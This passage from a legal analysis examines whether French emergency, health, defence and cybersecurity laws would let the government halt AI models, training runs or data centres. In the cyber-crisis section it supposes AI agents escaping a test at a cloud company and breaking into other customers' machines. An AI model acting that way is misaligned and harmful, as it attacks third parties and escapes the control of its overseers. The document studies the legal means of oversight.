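The best evidence in favour of the emergency comes from its first three months. A February 2016 report by the Assemblée nationale credited 3,320 searches with 394 arrests and the seizure of 560 weapons, and claimed that the measures had destabilised networks that supported terrorism. Didier Paris observed some agreement that the first days had been useful, and said the criticism was of what came later. Raimbourg and Poisson, one from the majority and one from the opposition, called the results modest.

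These figures don't measure how many attacks the emergency prevented, and probably nobody could work that out. The Nice attack took place during the emergency, at a time when the power to search had lapsed. The intelligence services did not know the attacker, so it is hard to see why anyone would have searched his home even if the power had been in force.

Supporters also say that the regime was closely supervised, and a fair amount of evidence supports them. The law committee gave itself the powers of a committee of inquiry for six months, published figures every week, and sent the interior minister 68 letters about individual cases. He answered every letter. From July 2016 the government had to send Parliament a copy of every order. But for the first eight months there was no complete national count of closures, protest bans or requisitions, and the duty to report covers only measures taken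 under the 1955 law. In 2024, a law-committee rapporteur at the Assemblée nationale complained that he had not received the legal act behind the TikTok block in New Caledonia, because the government had based the block on the doctrine of exceptional circumstances rather than on that law.

Court supervision was weaker for searches than for house arrest, because a judge could review a search only after it was over. By the end of October 2016, people had brought fewer than 50 court cases over searches, about 1% of the total. By the end of August, the state had received more than 200 compensation claims and settled 22 of them, for about €24,000 in total. These low numbers may mean that most people had little to complain about, but the two deputies also found the route to a remedy confusing. *Bilan des saisines consécutives à l’état d’urgence et action du Défenseur* (2016), a report by France's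 ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, recorded nearly 70 complaints in three months, half of them about searches. The ombudsman told deputies that some people had lost their jobs, and that in most cases people had been wrongly suspected.

Critics mainly charge that the emergency drifted from its purpose, and the record largely supports them. The authorities used it against climate activists and labour-law protesters, and local police used it for ordinary crime. Raimbourg and Poisson themselves wanted to refocus the regime, and warned that officials had grown used to the powers, which made them harder to give up. The think tank Terra Nova (2018) argued that official counts of foiled attacks were not an adequate basis for judging the regime, and called for stronger parliamentary scrutiny. The charge that the emergency simply became ordinary law is less convincing, because the powers that were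 kept have a narrower purpose and require a judge's permission for searches. Still, the state kept powers that it did not have before November 2015.

### Emergencies without a clear end

Emergencies over riots have been easier to end. In 2005 Parliament granted a three-month extension, but the government lifted the emergency early, in January 2006, once the riots were over. In 2024 the government did not seek an extension in New Caledonia. A terrorist threat has no comparable end point, and a politician who lifts an emergency risks being blamed for the next attack. On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that the emergency would end that month, but he reversed the decision within a day, after the Nice attack.

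An AI emergency could resemble either case. If the government stopped a service because hackers were using it in an attack, it could lift the order once the attack ended. If the problem was a specific defect, it could lift the order once the developer had repaired it, as Anthropic did during the American halt of June 2026. But if the government acted because of what a model can do, the danger would remain as long as someone could run the model, and other developers would probably build similar ones. After a few months, ministers would have to choose between asking Parliament for another extension, lifting the halt with the danger unchanged, and writing the power into ordinary law, the option ministers chose in 2017.

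A statute that authorised such a halt should therefore say what would end it, for example an independent test that the model must pass. Otherwise the courts might have to set a limit themselves. They could require new or additional evidence at each renewal, as the Conseil constitutionnel did for long house arrests. This works reasonably well for a person, whose behaviour continues to provide evidence either way. But a model that has been switched off causes no new incidents, so the government might be unable to justify renewing the halt even if the model was as dangerous as before. The developer, in turn, could hardly show that the model had become safe without permission to run it.

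## What did the health state of emergency add, and what is left of it?

Parliament created the health state of emergency on 23 March 2020 and set the whole regime to expire after about a year, whereas the 1955 law has no expiry date. Parliament postponed the expiry twice and repealed the regime in 2022. While it lasted, the Prime Minister could restrict any kind of business by decree to end a health disaster. The 1955 law contains no power this broad, and a government could perhaps have used the health power against an AI company.

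### The closures of March 2020

On 14 March 2020 the health minister, Olivier Véran, banned gatherings of more than 100 people and closed "non-essential" businesses to the public. He relied on Article L. 3131-1 of the Public Health Code, a 2004 provision that an earlier minister had used in 2009 to organise vaccination against swine flu. The article then allowed a minister facing a serious health threat to order "any measure" proportionate to the risk and appropriate to the time and place, according to the text reproduced in *CSP mesures urgences sanitaires* (2020), a compilation by SPLF, a society of lung specialists.

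Two days later, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe signed the decree that confined the population at home from noon on 17 March. Article L. 3131-1 gave its powers to the health minister, so Philippe relied instead on the doctrine of exceptional circumstances. *Les libertés économiques en période de crise sanitaire* explains that this doctrine let him sign an act normally reserved for the minister.

The Senate committee's report on the emergency bill, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (Bas, 2020), called the legal basis of these measures fragile. Article L. 3131-1 set no condition beyond proportionality, the Conseil constitutionnel had never examined it, and no minister had used it for anything so restrictive. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi d'urgence pour faire face à l'épidémie* (2020) accepted the legal basis of both measures but agreed that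 a health disaster called for a clear and organised framework.

An epidemic that endangers a whole country looks like a "public calamity", one of the two triggers in the 1955 law, so the government could have tried to declare an emergency under that law. *La fin des apparences*, an article in a human rights journal, points out that the government set the law aside even though this trigger seemed to fit. The government's impact study of 18 March does not explain why. It considers relying on existing health and police powers, adding to Article L. 3131-1 and creating a separate regime, but does not list the 1955 law as an option. A speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale later said only that the 1955 regime, which he called a security emergency, was unsuited to the crisis.

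Some of the legal scholars surveyed in Gerblat's *État d'urgence sanitaire* (2020) thought that the epidemic qualified as a calamity under the 1955 law, and that Parliament could have made small changes to that law instead of creating a new regime. They were probably right that the epidemic qualified. But the 1955 law gives no power to quarantine people or to close ordinary shops, so the changes would not have been very small.

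### How an emergency began

The government could declare a health emergency when a health disaster endangered the population's health "by its nature and gravity". It did so by a reasoned decree in the Council of Ministers, based on a report by the health minister, and had to publish the scientific data behind the decision. Only a statute could extend the emergency beyond one month.

The government's bill had copied the twelve-day limit from the 1955 law. The Conseil d'État proposed a month instead, because of the nature of a health disaster. It also proposed dropping the rule that an extension lapses when the government resigns or the President dissolves the Assembly. France's national human rights commission, the CNCDH (2020), objected to the longer period and to the conditions for declaring the emergency. It thought the conditions were so imprecise that a government might use them in almost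 any circumstances. The Conseil d'État had found them precise enough.

The commission's point about the wording was reasonable, because the trigger did not mention infection and the bill had cited epidemics only as one example of a health disaster. If a cyberattack had left hospitals unable to treat patients for weeks, a government could have argued that this was a health disaster. The Conseil d'État described two levels of crisis. A threat allowed the health minister to act under Article L. 3131-1, but the Prime Minister's heavier powers required an established disaster, so a forecast would not have been enough to use them.

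A committee of scientists had to meet as soon as an emergency began. The President of the Republic appointed its chair, and the presidents of the two chambers each chose a member. The committee published opinions on the disaster, the measures that might end it and how long those measures should last. Parliament needed the committee's opinion before extending an emergency, but neither Parliament nor the government had to follow it. The law did not require the members to be doctors, so a government dealing with an AI-related outbreak could have appointed computer scientists.

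The law of 23 March itself declared the first emergency, without a decree, for two months. Parliament then extended it to 10 July 2020. The government declared a second one by decree on 14 October 2020. Parliament extended it to 16 February 2021, according to a Sénat report, and then to 1 June. Later emergencies covered only overseas territories. For example, the government planned one in La Réunion until the end of March 2022, according to its impact study for a bill of December 2021.

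### The powers over businesses

The government had asked for the power to take all "general measures" limiting freedom of movement, enterprise and assembly. The Senate committee found this too vague. As Bas recalled, the Conseil constitutionnel had struck down parts of the 1955 law because Parliament had not set enough limits on them. The committee replaced the general power with a list, which had ten items in Article L. 3131-15 as adopted. Five restricted people's movements and gatherings, one concerned access to medicines, and the other four applied mainly to businesses.

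The Prime Minister could temporarily close meeting places and categories of "establishments open to the public", except those supplying essential goods or services. The order of 14 March had already closed restaurants, bars, shopping centres, museums, dance halls and indoor sports venues. The *Décret n° 2020-293 du 23 mars 2020 modifié* (2020) took its categories from the fire-safety rules in the building code and banned listed businesses from receiving the public. Restaurants could still prepare food for delivery and takeaway.

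The Prime Minister could requisition any goods and services needed to fight the disaster, together with the staff to run them. The government used this power in the decree of 23 March to take stocks of face masks. Anyone who refused a requisition risked six months in prison and a €10,000 fine. The state could have taken over a data centre to run epidemic models, but requisitioning one to shut it down would have faced the same objection as under the 1955 law.

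The government could temporarily control the price of products in short supply, and it capped the price of hand sanitiser. Price controls would not stop an AI system, and capping the price of computing time would, if anything, help its developer.

The last item was a residual power that allowed the Prime Minister to take any other regulatory measure limiting freedom of enterprise, for the sole purpose of ending the health disaster. For businesses, this kept much of the breadth the Senate committee had objected to.

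Every measure had to be strictly proportionate to the health risk, and the government had to lift it as soon as it was no longer necessary. At the suggestion of the Conseil d'État, the law also allowed officials to carry out a measure themselves if someone refused to comply, a power that would have mattered more than the fines in the case of a data centre.

### Could the Prime Minister have closed a data centre?

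The closure power would almost certainly not have been enough to shut a data centre. The building code treats a place as open to the public if it admits people other than its staff, whether freely, for payment or for a meeting. Most data centres admit almost no outsiders, and their customers connect remotely. There is some room for argument, because companies that rent space for their own servers often send technicians who are not on the operator's staff. But the government used fire-safety categories such as shops, restaurants and museums, and there is no such category for server halls.

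Even if a court had accepted that argument, the closure would have achieved as little as closing the building under the 1955 law, because the decree did not stop businesses from working behind closed doors. The government had no reason to design the power differently, since its purpose was to keep people from spreading the virus when they met. The exception for essential services would also have been an obstacle if hospitals or payment systems relied on the same building.

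The residual power was much more promising. Running a data centre and selling access to a chatbot are both businesses, so a decree suspending either would have limited freedom of enterprise. The power applied whether or not the public could enter the building, so it could have covered a data centre, but only if stopping the computers would help to end a health disaster already under way. A ban on training a more dangerous model would normally have failed this test, because a model that nobody can use yet does not contribute to a current outbreak.

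The measure also had to be "regulatory", which in French law means a general rule rather than a decision about a named company. This was mostly a drafting problem, because the Prime Minister could have suspended all online services that helped users make a particular pathogen, and authorised prefects to apply the rule to individual companies.

Users' rights would have been a more serious difficulty, since the item mentioned only freedom of enterprise and not freedom of communication, which protects access to online services. The government could have replied that every closure affects customers, and that nobody thought it needed a separate power over diners to close restaurants. This argument is stronger for an order telling a provider to suspend its service than for one telling internet access companies to block it, because blocking restricts communication more directly.

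### What Parliament repealed in 2022

The government tried to make the regime permanent. In December 2020 it sent the Conseil d'État a bill that would have kept the health emergency and added a milder "state of health crisis", according to the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi instituant un régime pérenne de gestion* (2020). Parliament never debated the bill and instead postponed the regime's expiry, first to 31 December 2021 and then to 31 July 2022.

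In June 2022 the Conseil d'État, as quoted in an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, noted that the articles on the health emergency would stay in the code after 31 July but that nobody would be able to use them. The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi mettant fin aux régimes d'exception* (2022), repealed them, ending the Prime Minister's powers, the declaration procedure and the scientific committee from 1 August 2022. The Sénat passed it by 209 votes to 30, and it became the law of 30 July 2022.

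The repeal law kept the code's older requisition powers, which let prefects and the Prime Minister take over goods and services when the health situation justifies it. The health minister also kept Article L. 3131-1, which still requires only a serious threat. But Parliament had rewritten that article during the pandemic, and the minister can no longer order "any measure". The article now covers measures on the organisation and operation of the health system, and the quarantine or isolation of individuals.

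The *Arrêté du 30 juillet modifiant l'arrêté du 1er juin 2021* (2022), which has the same date as the repeal law, gives an idea of what this means in practice. It cites Article L. 3131-1 alongside the code's provisions on pharmacies and medical laboratories. A minister could use the article to reorganise testing or tell hospitals how to share out patients. An AI service that a hospital uses for diagnosis is arguably part of the health system, so the minister might be able to order hospitals to stop using it if the service was making an epidemic worse. A general-purpose chatbot or a commercial data centre is not part of the health system on any ordinary reading.

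To order anything like the old business closures, the government would therefore have to go back to Parliament, unless the courts accepted another basis, such as exceptional circumstances. Bas, who was also the rapporteur for the repeal bill, told senators during the debate that a government wanting exceptional powers in a future health crisis would have to negotiate them with Parliament one by one, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Confinement, passe sanitaire et port du masque*. The repeal law also gave the government three months to review its powers against pandemics and, if necessary, redefine them without an exceptional regime.

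### An engineered outbreak

Imagine a group releases a modified virus in Lyon and hundreds of people fall ill. The police seize one member's computer and find months of conversations in which a publicly available AI model helped the group grow the virus and make it spread more easily. The other members are still free and still using the model under other accounts, and investigators believe they are preparing another release.

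The regime of 2020 would have suited this case fairly well. The trigger did not depend on whether a disease was natural or man-made, and the outbreak would have been an established disaster. Because the group was still getting help from the service, the Prime Minister could have argued that suspending it would remove one cause of the disaster. The provider's best argument would have been that a full suspension was disproportionate because it could close the group's accounts and block the dangerous questions instead. If it had tried both and the group kept getting help, the case for a suspension would have been strong.

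The case would have been much weaker if the group had finished its work before the first release. The virus would then have spread from person to person without further help, and switching off the model would not have prevented any infections in that outbreak. A shutdown might have stopped somebody else from causing another outbreak, but the residual power covered only measures to end the current disaster. The government would have had to show, probably with the provider's own records, that the model was still contributing to that disaster.

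Today the health minister could isolate patients, quarantine their contacts and reorganise hospitals, but could not act against the model. The government could also declare an emergency under the 1955 law, since a deliberate release would easily count as a serious breach of public order. This would help the police search for the remaining members, but it would not give the interior minister power over the chatbot unless the model also promoted terrorism.

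The government would probably ask Parliament for a new power, as it did in 2020. The Conseil d'État received that bill on 17 March, and Parliament had passed it six days later. Six days may be too long if a second release is imminent, but it is also little time to draft a good law, and ministers would be tempted to copy the 2020 wording. That wording would let them suspend the service while the group was using it, but they would have to lift the suspension once the outbreak was over, even if the model could help the next group in the same way. To avoid this, the new law would have to cover preventing another outbreak as well as ending the current one. If people had already downloaded the model's weights, neither wording would stop the group from running its own copy.

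## Do France's defence laws reach data centres and their operators?

A model that could help the next group of attackers, but has not yet done so, is a threat rather than a disaster. Neither the 1955 law nor the 2020 health regime was well suited to threats. Defence law focuses more on them, and it also gives the state standing powers over companies that run essential infrastructure, which may include data centres.

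### The national security alert

Article 35 of *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* created the national security alert by adding Articles L. 2143-1 to L. 2143-8 to the Defence Code. A decree in the Council of Ministers can declare the alert in all or part of France in response to a "grave and current threat". The threat may be to national security, in particular to the activities essential to the nation's life or to the protection of the population. A threat also qualifies if it justifies honouring France's defence commitments or deploying French or allied forces in France at short notice.

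An AI crisis would fit the national-security wording more easily than it fits the 1955 law, because the government would not have to point to a breach of public order or wait for damage. The hard case is again the developer two weeks from finishing a model that could disable power grids. The government would argue that the threat exists now because training is under way, even though the harm lies in the future. The developer would reply that "current" has to mean more than "possible soon", or the word adds nothing. Courts have given the executive wide discretion over declarations under the 1955 law. If they did the same here, the government would probably win, provided it had solid evidence about the model.

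An alert can last two months. Only a statute can extend it, and that statute must set the length of the extension. The government must inform both chambers without delay of the declaration and the measures it takes.

The declaration gives the government little power over private companies. Most of its eight articles free the state from rules that would slow it down. The state can sign certain defence contracts under lighter procurement rules. It can also put up buildings for the armed forces or displaced civilians without the usual planning formalities and, case by case, without an environmental assessment. Authorities named by decree can depart from national or local regulations in six fields, including transport, electronic communications and export controls on strategic products.

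Article L. 2143-4 mentions electronic communications, but it does not give the government a power to block a chatbot. It only suspends regulations, meaning decrees and lesser orders but not statutes, and only for an authority that already has a power in defence matters. An official could skip a notice period that a decree had attached to an existing power, but would not gain a new power to block a service. The constitutional rule that only statute can limit access to online services would still apply, as would the EU regulation that generally forbids internet access companies from blocking content unless the law requires it.

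During an alert, the health minister can order any measure on the organisation and operation of the health system to keep essential activities going and to support the armed forces. This power resembles the one the minister kept in 2022, except that a security threat triggers it instead of a health threat. It would reach AI tools only if they were used in the health system.

### Control of access to an operator's systems

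Article L. 2143-2 comes closest to covering data centres. It lets the government extend the security perimeters of the 2017 counter-terrorism law to protect operators of vital importance, which are public or private bodies whose activity the nation cannot do without. The article requires a decree in the Council of Ministers, and each measure must be necessary to respond to the threat behind the alert.

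It can also impose rules on a wider group of operators, which the administration designates because disrupting their activity could seriously harm the economy or society and the nation's defence or security. A large data centre that hosts hospitals or banks would plausibly qualify. Operators in this group must immediately report any incident that might threaten the continuity of their activity, or face a €150,000 fine, which already applies to managers of vital operators. People who need physical or remote access to their sites, networks or systems may need an authorisation, which requires a background check.

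A government might try to use the access rule to stop a training run by having authorisation refused to everyone working on it. The wording makes this difficult, because the authorisation follows an opinion from the competent administrative authority, which suggests that the operator makes the decision on the state's advice. A run that has already started would also continue without anyone logging in, at least until a machine fails.

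The rule could have more effect on a public chatbot, because every user has remote access to a system that the provider needs for its business. If every user needed a background check, the provider would have to close the service, much as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it could not check nationalities. But the rule is meant to protect operators from saboteurs and spies. A government that used it to protect the public from the operator would be misusing the power and would probably lose in court.

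None of the eight articles expressly allows the state to order a private company to suspend its activity. Social Mag's *LPM* (2026) reported that the alert covers requisitions of land, equipment and labour, but Article 35 contains no requisition power. Requisition powers are in another part of the Defence Code and do not depend on an alert.

Other articles of the law of 16 August are meant to keep operators running. The state will be able to order a vital operator to keep up to six months' stock of strategic parts and materials at the operator's expense. Operators must also identify the suppliers whose failure would endanger their work.

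Article L. 1339-2, which the same law widened, could delay a training run as a side effect. It lets the state require a company with a defence or security contract to carry it out before all its other commitments. If a data-centre company hosted work for the armed forces and had no spare machines, a commercial training run might have to wait. The order would last only while the state needed the machines, and the commercial customer could rent others elsewhere.

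### The opinion and the ruling on the alert

The Conseil d'État examined the bill on 26 March 2026. Its *Avis sur un projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026) linked the alert to the central scenario of the government's 2025 strategic review, in which French forces take part in a major war near Europe by 2030 while adversaries try to destabilise France at home. The existing regimes did not suit that scenario. General mobilisation and the *mise en garde*, a preparatory regime just below it, were too heavy because they assume a situation close to war, while the state of emergency was designed to protect public order.

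The Conseil d'État found the trigger precise enough. It noted that, apart from the lighter procurement rules, the declaration would not by itself activate any exceptional measure, and that the government would have to show that each measure was necessary, suitable and proportionate. It also recommended that all departures from the regulations end with the alert, and that the government skip mandatory consultations only for acts needed to respond to the threat. The final law includes both limits.

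This reasoning could make it harder for a government to defend an alert declared over a French AI model with no foreign power involved. The wording of the trigger covers such a case, but the Conseil d'État justified the restrictions on access by citing threats linked to a massive engagement of French forces in Europe. The opinion does not bind the courts, but an operator's lawyers would cite it.

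More than sixty deputies from the left-wing party La France insoumise and the Green, Communist and overseas groups challenged six articles of the law before it took effect, according to Social Mag. In decision 2026-907 DC of 6 August 2026, the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the contested provisions. It added no reservations (binding conditions on how to read the text), according to Informations ouvrières' *Loi de programmation militaire* (2026). The newspaper, which opposed the law, said the deputies had invoked privacy, freedom of expression, freedom of enterprise and property. The Conseil found limits on some of these freedoms justified and proportionate in the interests of national defence.

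The ruling makes the alert harder to challenge on constitutional grounds than the 1955 law was in November 2015, when nobody referred the first extension statute to the Conseil. A litigant cannot normally raise a priority constitutional question against a provision that the Conseil has already declared constitutional, unless circumstances have changed. But the ruling adds no powers to the law, so if the government closed a data centre under an alert, the operator could still argue that none of the eight articles authorised the order.

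### Requisitioning a data centre to switch it off

Several other powers apply without any declaration:

| Power | When it applies | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Requisition by decree, Defence Code | Current or foreseeable threat to essential activities, the population, the territory or the institutions | Anyone whose goods or services are needed |
| Requisition by a prefect, local authorities code, Article L. 2215-1 | Urgent threat to public order that the prefect's other means cannot handle | People and companies in the department |
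| Cyber-crisis measures, Defence Code, Article L. 1332-6-4 | Major crisis threatening or affecting the security of information systems | Operators of vital importance |
| Neutralising an attack, Defence Code, Article L. 2321-2 | Computer attack on systems that matter to the nation's economy, security or survival | State services themselves |
| Domain-name measures, Defence Code, Article L. 2321-2-3 | Threat to national security from the use of a domain name | Holders of names, and companies that register or look them up |

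The law of 1 August 2023 rewrote the Defence Code's rules on requisitions. The government can now order requisitions by decree in the Council of Ministers against a threat that is only foreseeable. In urgent cases, the Prime Minister can order them by decree to safeguard national defence. Requisitions must be proportionate and a last resort, and the state must pay compensation.

The state could arguably use this power to switch something off. The rules cover the people, goods and services necessary to counter the threat, and they do not require the state to use what it requisitions. If the threat comes from machines that are running, taking control of them counters it. The state could also requisition the operator's engineers to carry out an orderly shutdown, which is a service in the ordinary sense of the word.

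However, French governments have normally used requisitions to obtain something they lacked. During the strikes of October 2010, prefects called up refinery and depot workers to get fuel moving again. Ordering a company to stop working gets the state nothing it lacked. Such an order is a ban, and a ban on a lawful business needs its own legal basis and safeguards. A judge might well suspect that the government was using a requisition because it had no power to close the company.

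The objection is much stronger against a long shutdown than a short one. If hackers had taken over a data centre, the state could requisition it for two days, isolate the infected machines with the help of the operator's staff, and hand it back. A court would probably see this as an ordinary requisition. Keeping a lawful developer's machines off for a year because ministers were worried about its model would look like a ban with compensation, and the compensation could be very large. A middle course would be to requisition the machines reserved for a training run and use them, for example, to test the developer's existing models for dangerous abilities. This would stop the run and give the state a real use for the machines, but the government would have to show that it needed those particular ones.

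The prefect's power may be more useful, although it is not part of defence law. In an emergency, Article L. 2215-1 lets the prefect requisition goods and services, and call up the people needed to run them, if an actual or foreseeable threat to public order requires it and the prefect's other means are no longer enough. The prefect can also "prescribe any useful measure" until the threat has ended. Read literally, this includes switching off a computer. An operator would argue that the phrase only covers measures that help to carry out a requisition, because it appears in a sentence about requisitions.

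Even on the broad reading, the order would have to be narrow. In October 2010 an administrative court suspended the requisition of the Grandpuits refinery because it called up nearly the whole workforce. A few days later the Conseil d'État let a more limited order stand at the Gargenville fuel depot. By analogy, an order to isolate one customer's machines would be more likely to survive a court challenge than an order to close the building.

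In a crisis close to war, the government could also stop a data centre by restricting its energy supply. General mobilisation and the *mise en garde* allow the state to control and ration energy, and a data centre cannot run for long on its backup generators.

### Orders and operations in a cyber crisis

Under Article L. 1332-6-4, which dates from 2013, the Prime Minister can decide what measures operators of vital importance must take in a major crisis that threatens or affects the security of information systems. The article does not list the measures, but they very probably include disconnecting an infected system, since that is an obvious way to contain a cyberattack.

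The main limit of the rules on vital operators is the group of companies they bind. As the Conseil d'État describes them, vital operators run activities whose loss would greatly reduce the nation's military or economic potential, its security or its capacity to survive, or which may gravely endanger the population. The list of operators, which the state keeps secret, may include companies that run data centres or telecommunications networks. But a small developer with a dangerous model and few customers would not qualify on the first ground, because its loss would do the country little harm. The provision behind the second ground concerns sites that would endanger people if someone damaged or destroyed them, such as chemical plants, whereas the danger from an AI model normally comes from using it.

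Suppose AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escape from a test at a French cloud company and start breaking into other customers' machines. If the company is on the list of vital operators, the Prime Minister could order it to disconnect the agents' machines. If it is not, the Prime Minister might order a listed network operator to cut the traffic. That order would be easier to challenge, because the article is part of the rules on the security of listed operators' own systems, and the order would cut off an unlisted company. The cut would also be harder to defend the longer it lasted after the attack.

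The power would be less useful if the model was running normally and hackers were using it to attack somebody else. There might well be a major cyber crisis, but the provider's own systems would be secure. An order to withdraw the model would protect other people's systems from the provider's product, and the article does not clearly authorise such an order.

Article L. 2321-2 allows the state to act without giving anyone an order. During an attack on systems that matter to the nation's economy, security or survival, state services can enter the systems from which the attack comes, study it and neutralise its effects. In October 2026, an attack hit supermarket refrigeration, and France has since attributed it to Iran, according to Boursorama's *Les députés adoptent le projet de loi cybersécurité*. If the attack was serious enough and the attackers had controlled the refrigerators from rented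 machines in a French data centre, officials could in principle have entered those machines and shut down the attack software. They could also, in principle, shut down an AI agent carrying out such an attack.

The law is less clear when the attack software runs in one place and queries a commercial chatbot hosted in another. If the software relies on the model for instructions at every step, the model is arguably part of the source of the attack. But disabling it would also cut off every other user, even though the provider could close the attackers' account within minutes. In either case, the power covers neutralising an attack and would not justify keeping a model offline afterwards to prevent further misuse.

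Under a power added in 2023, Anssi, the state's cybersecurity agency, can act when the use of a domain name (the address people type to reach a website) threatens national security. If hackers have hijacked an innocent owner's domain name, Anssi first gives the owner time to deal with the problem. If the owner doesn't resolve it, Anssi can have the name blocked or suspended. Anssi doesn't have to give the owner this time if the name was registered for an attack.

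These rules target domain names that attackers use, for instance to send commands to infected computers. A popular chatbot's address would rarely fit, because the threat would come from the model's answers, not from the domain name. Even if Anssi had the name blocked, some users could get round this by changing a setting on their computer, and the company could continue training the model.

### What the Résilience bill would change

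On 17 November 2026 the Assemblée nationale passed the Résilience bill at first reading by 464 votes to 64, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). Every political group except La France insoumise supported it. The Sénat had passed its own version in March 2025, so seven deputies and seven senators still had to agree on a joint text for both chambers to vote on.

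The bill puts three EU directives into French law. The most important, NIS2, sets cybersecurity duties for companies and public bodies in 18 sectors, and France should have transposed it by 17 October 2024. In July 2026 the European Commission took France to court over the delay. The minister for digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, said more than 18,000 organisations were covered, while Clubic's *Projet de loi NIS 2* put the number at nearly 15,000. The government has not yet settled the list.

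NIS2 explicitly covers data-centre and cloud providers, so many of the companies that rent out machines for AI would have to comply. They would send Anssi a first warning of a major incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. For the most important organisations, known in the bill as essential entities, fines could reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anssi does not expect full compliance until the end of 2028.

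The bill matters for halting AI systems because it would let Anssi give orders to far more companies. Anssi's director, Vincent Strubel, told deputies in October that the texts would give the agency a binding power it lacks today, according to Boursorama's *Cybersécurité*. Clubic reports that Anssi could require an organisation to take "the measures necessary to avoid an incident or remedy it". In the case of the escaped AI agents, those measures could plausibly include shutting down the machines they were running on. Anssi could order this even if the cloud company was not a vital operator and there was no major national crisis.

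But the directive defines an incident as an event that compromises data or the services that a computer system provides. A cloud company whose customer is training a dangerous model has not suffered an incident, because the machines are doing what the customer paid for. Anssi could perhaps intervene if thieves were about to steal the model's weights, since theft compromises data. Even then, it would most naturally order the company to secure the weights, and a halt would be justified only if the company could not do so while training continued.

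One of the other directives updates the rules on vital operators, so the article numbers and some of the duties described above may change once the bill becomes law.

### Did France need another crisis regime?

The government's main argument for the alert, which the Conseil d'État accepted, is that hostile states can disrupt a country without starting a war or a riot, and that the older regimes do not fit such a situation well. Hugues Moutouh, a prefect, has also argued that the existing regimes are inadequate in a major crisis.

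Critics mainly complain that the trigger is too vague. One amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale contrasted it with the state of siege, which depends on specific, observable conditions. According to the amendment, no hard fact would restrain a government, because opinions can differ widely on whether a threat to the "continuity of essential activities" is grave and current. The complaint has some force, since a government could easily have described the attack on supermarket refrigeration as a threat to the food supply, even though the attack did little lasting damage to the country.

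Other deputies tried to give Parliament a larger role. In another amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the Green group wanted a statute to authorise each alert in advance. In *Amendement N° DN138*, Récalde, Pic and colleagues (2026) proposed that the government inform Parliament within three days of the decree and that a debate follow. In *Amendement N°360*, Girard, Hervieu and Chatelain (2026) wanted to cut the initial period from two months to one. None of these proposals is in the final law. Requiring a statute first would have defeated the purpose of a fast response. The other two proposals would have put little burden on the government, and two months is a long time to go without a vote when a state of emergency needs one after twelve days.

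On AI, Moutouh has a point about powers. The government already has several triggers that an AI crisis could meet, and the alert adds one more. It still lacks a provision setting out who can order a company to suspend a particular service or training run, on what evidence and for how long. Parliament could add such a provision to the alert, but the trigger's broad wording would then become a problem. The Conseil d'État approved that wording for a regime that mostly relaxes the state's own rules. If the regime also included a power to shut down private companies, the wording would look much more like the parts of the 1955 law that the Conseil constitutionnel struck down because Parliament had set too few limits.

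## Can the government act when no statute fits?

If no statute fits, ministers may still be able to halt an AI system under the doctrine of exceptional circumstances. This doctrine lets the administration issue an order that no statute authorises, or even one that contradicts a statute, and defend it in court afterwards. The administrative courts developed the doctrine over the past century, and in April 2025 the Conseil d'État explained how it applies to shutting off an online service.

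### A doctrine from the First World War

A law of 1905 gave French civil servants the right to see their personnel files before any disciplinary penalty. On 10 September 1914 the President suspended that right by decree for the duration of the war. Massot (2013) recalls in *Le Conseil d'État face aux circonstances exceptionnelles* that the battle of the Marne ended that day and that the government had already left Paris for Bordeaux.

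Two years later the war minister dismissed Heyriès, a civilian draughtsman with the military engineers in Nice. Heyriès argued that he had a right to see his file and that a decree could not suspend a statute. The second point is normally correct, but the Conseil d'État upheld the dismissal in 1918. It reasoned that the President had a constitutional duty to keep public services running at all times and that the 1905 rule would often have prevented disciplinary action in wartime, so he could issue the indispensable measures himself. The decree also let people ask for a review of their case after the war.

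Eight months later the court took a similar approach to police powers. In 1916 the admiral in command at Toulon, a port full of troops on their way to or from the East, had forbidden bars to serve or admit prostitutes and banned women from working in them. Two women, Dol and Laurent, challenged his orders. The Conseil d'État held that police powers reach further in war than in peace, and that their extent depends on the time and place, the people concerned and the danger. It upheld the orders, including the limits on the bar owners' freedom of trade, so the doctrine has covered restrictions on businesses almost from the start.

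Courts later applied the doctrine outside wartime. In the summer of 1976 La Soufrière, a volcano in Guadeloupe, became unusually active, and a major eruption was expected in mid-August. The prefect evacuated the area, closed roads and stopped some merchant ships from sailing. According to *La légalité de crise*, the Conseil d'État approved these measures in 1983 because of the urgency and the limited area they covered. Édouard Philippe's lockdown decree of March 2020 also rested on the doctrine.

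Courts have sometimes ruled against the government. During the unrest of May 1968, the education minister cancelled examinations, and the Conseil d'État ruled in 1969 that this had been unnecessary because he could have adapted them instead.

### Two weeks without TikTok

New Caledonia is a French Pacific territory with a long-running independence movement. A 1998 agreement had limited voting for its local parliament to people who already lived there and their descendants. In May 2024 the Assemblée nationale passed a constitutional bill to widen this electorate, which would have changed the indigenous Kanak share of voters.

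Riots began on 13 May. Armed groups fought in the streets, roadblocks cut off much of the territory, and prisoners mutinied in Nouméa, the capital. By 23 May, six people had died and more than 170 had been injured.

On 14 May Prime Minister Gabriel Attal decided to block TikTok throughout the territory. According to The Local, he claimed that people were using it to organise and encourage the violence. The block began the next day, when the government also declared a state of emergency. It was easy to carry out because one public body, the Office des postes et télécommunications, ran the only mobile network. The state of emergency lapsed after twelve days, and Attal lifted the block on 29 May.

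At first, nobody outside the government knew the legal basis for blocking TikTok in New Caledonia. The digital rights association La Quadrature du Net (2024) had to challenge a decision "revealed by the Prime Minister and by the press". The association's *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* recounts that lawyers and journalists assumed the government was relying on the 1955 law's power over websites that promote terrorism. On 20 May, the Prime Minister's lawyers told the court that he had relied solely on exceptional circumstances.

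His office also argued that TikTok had made the violence much easier to organise. Its evidence consisted of screenshots. The Ligue des droits de l'homme, which had brought its own challenge, replied that the videos described events or gave warnings, and that none called for violence. According to La Quadrature du Net, officials admitted at the hearing that they had picked TikTok because its users had the same profile as the rioters. Both associations were parties to the case, so their accounts are not neutral. The Conseil d'État later found that people had used TikTok to spread content inciting violence, and that its algorithms had spread this content very quickly.

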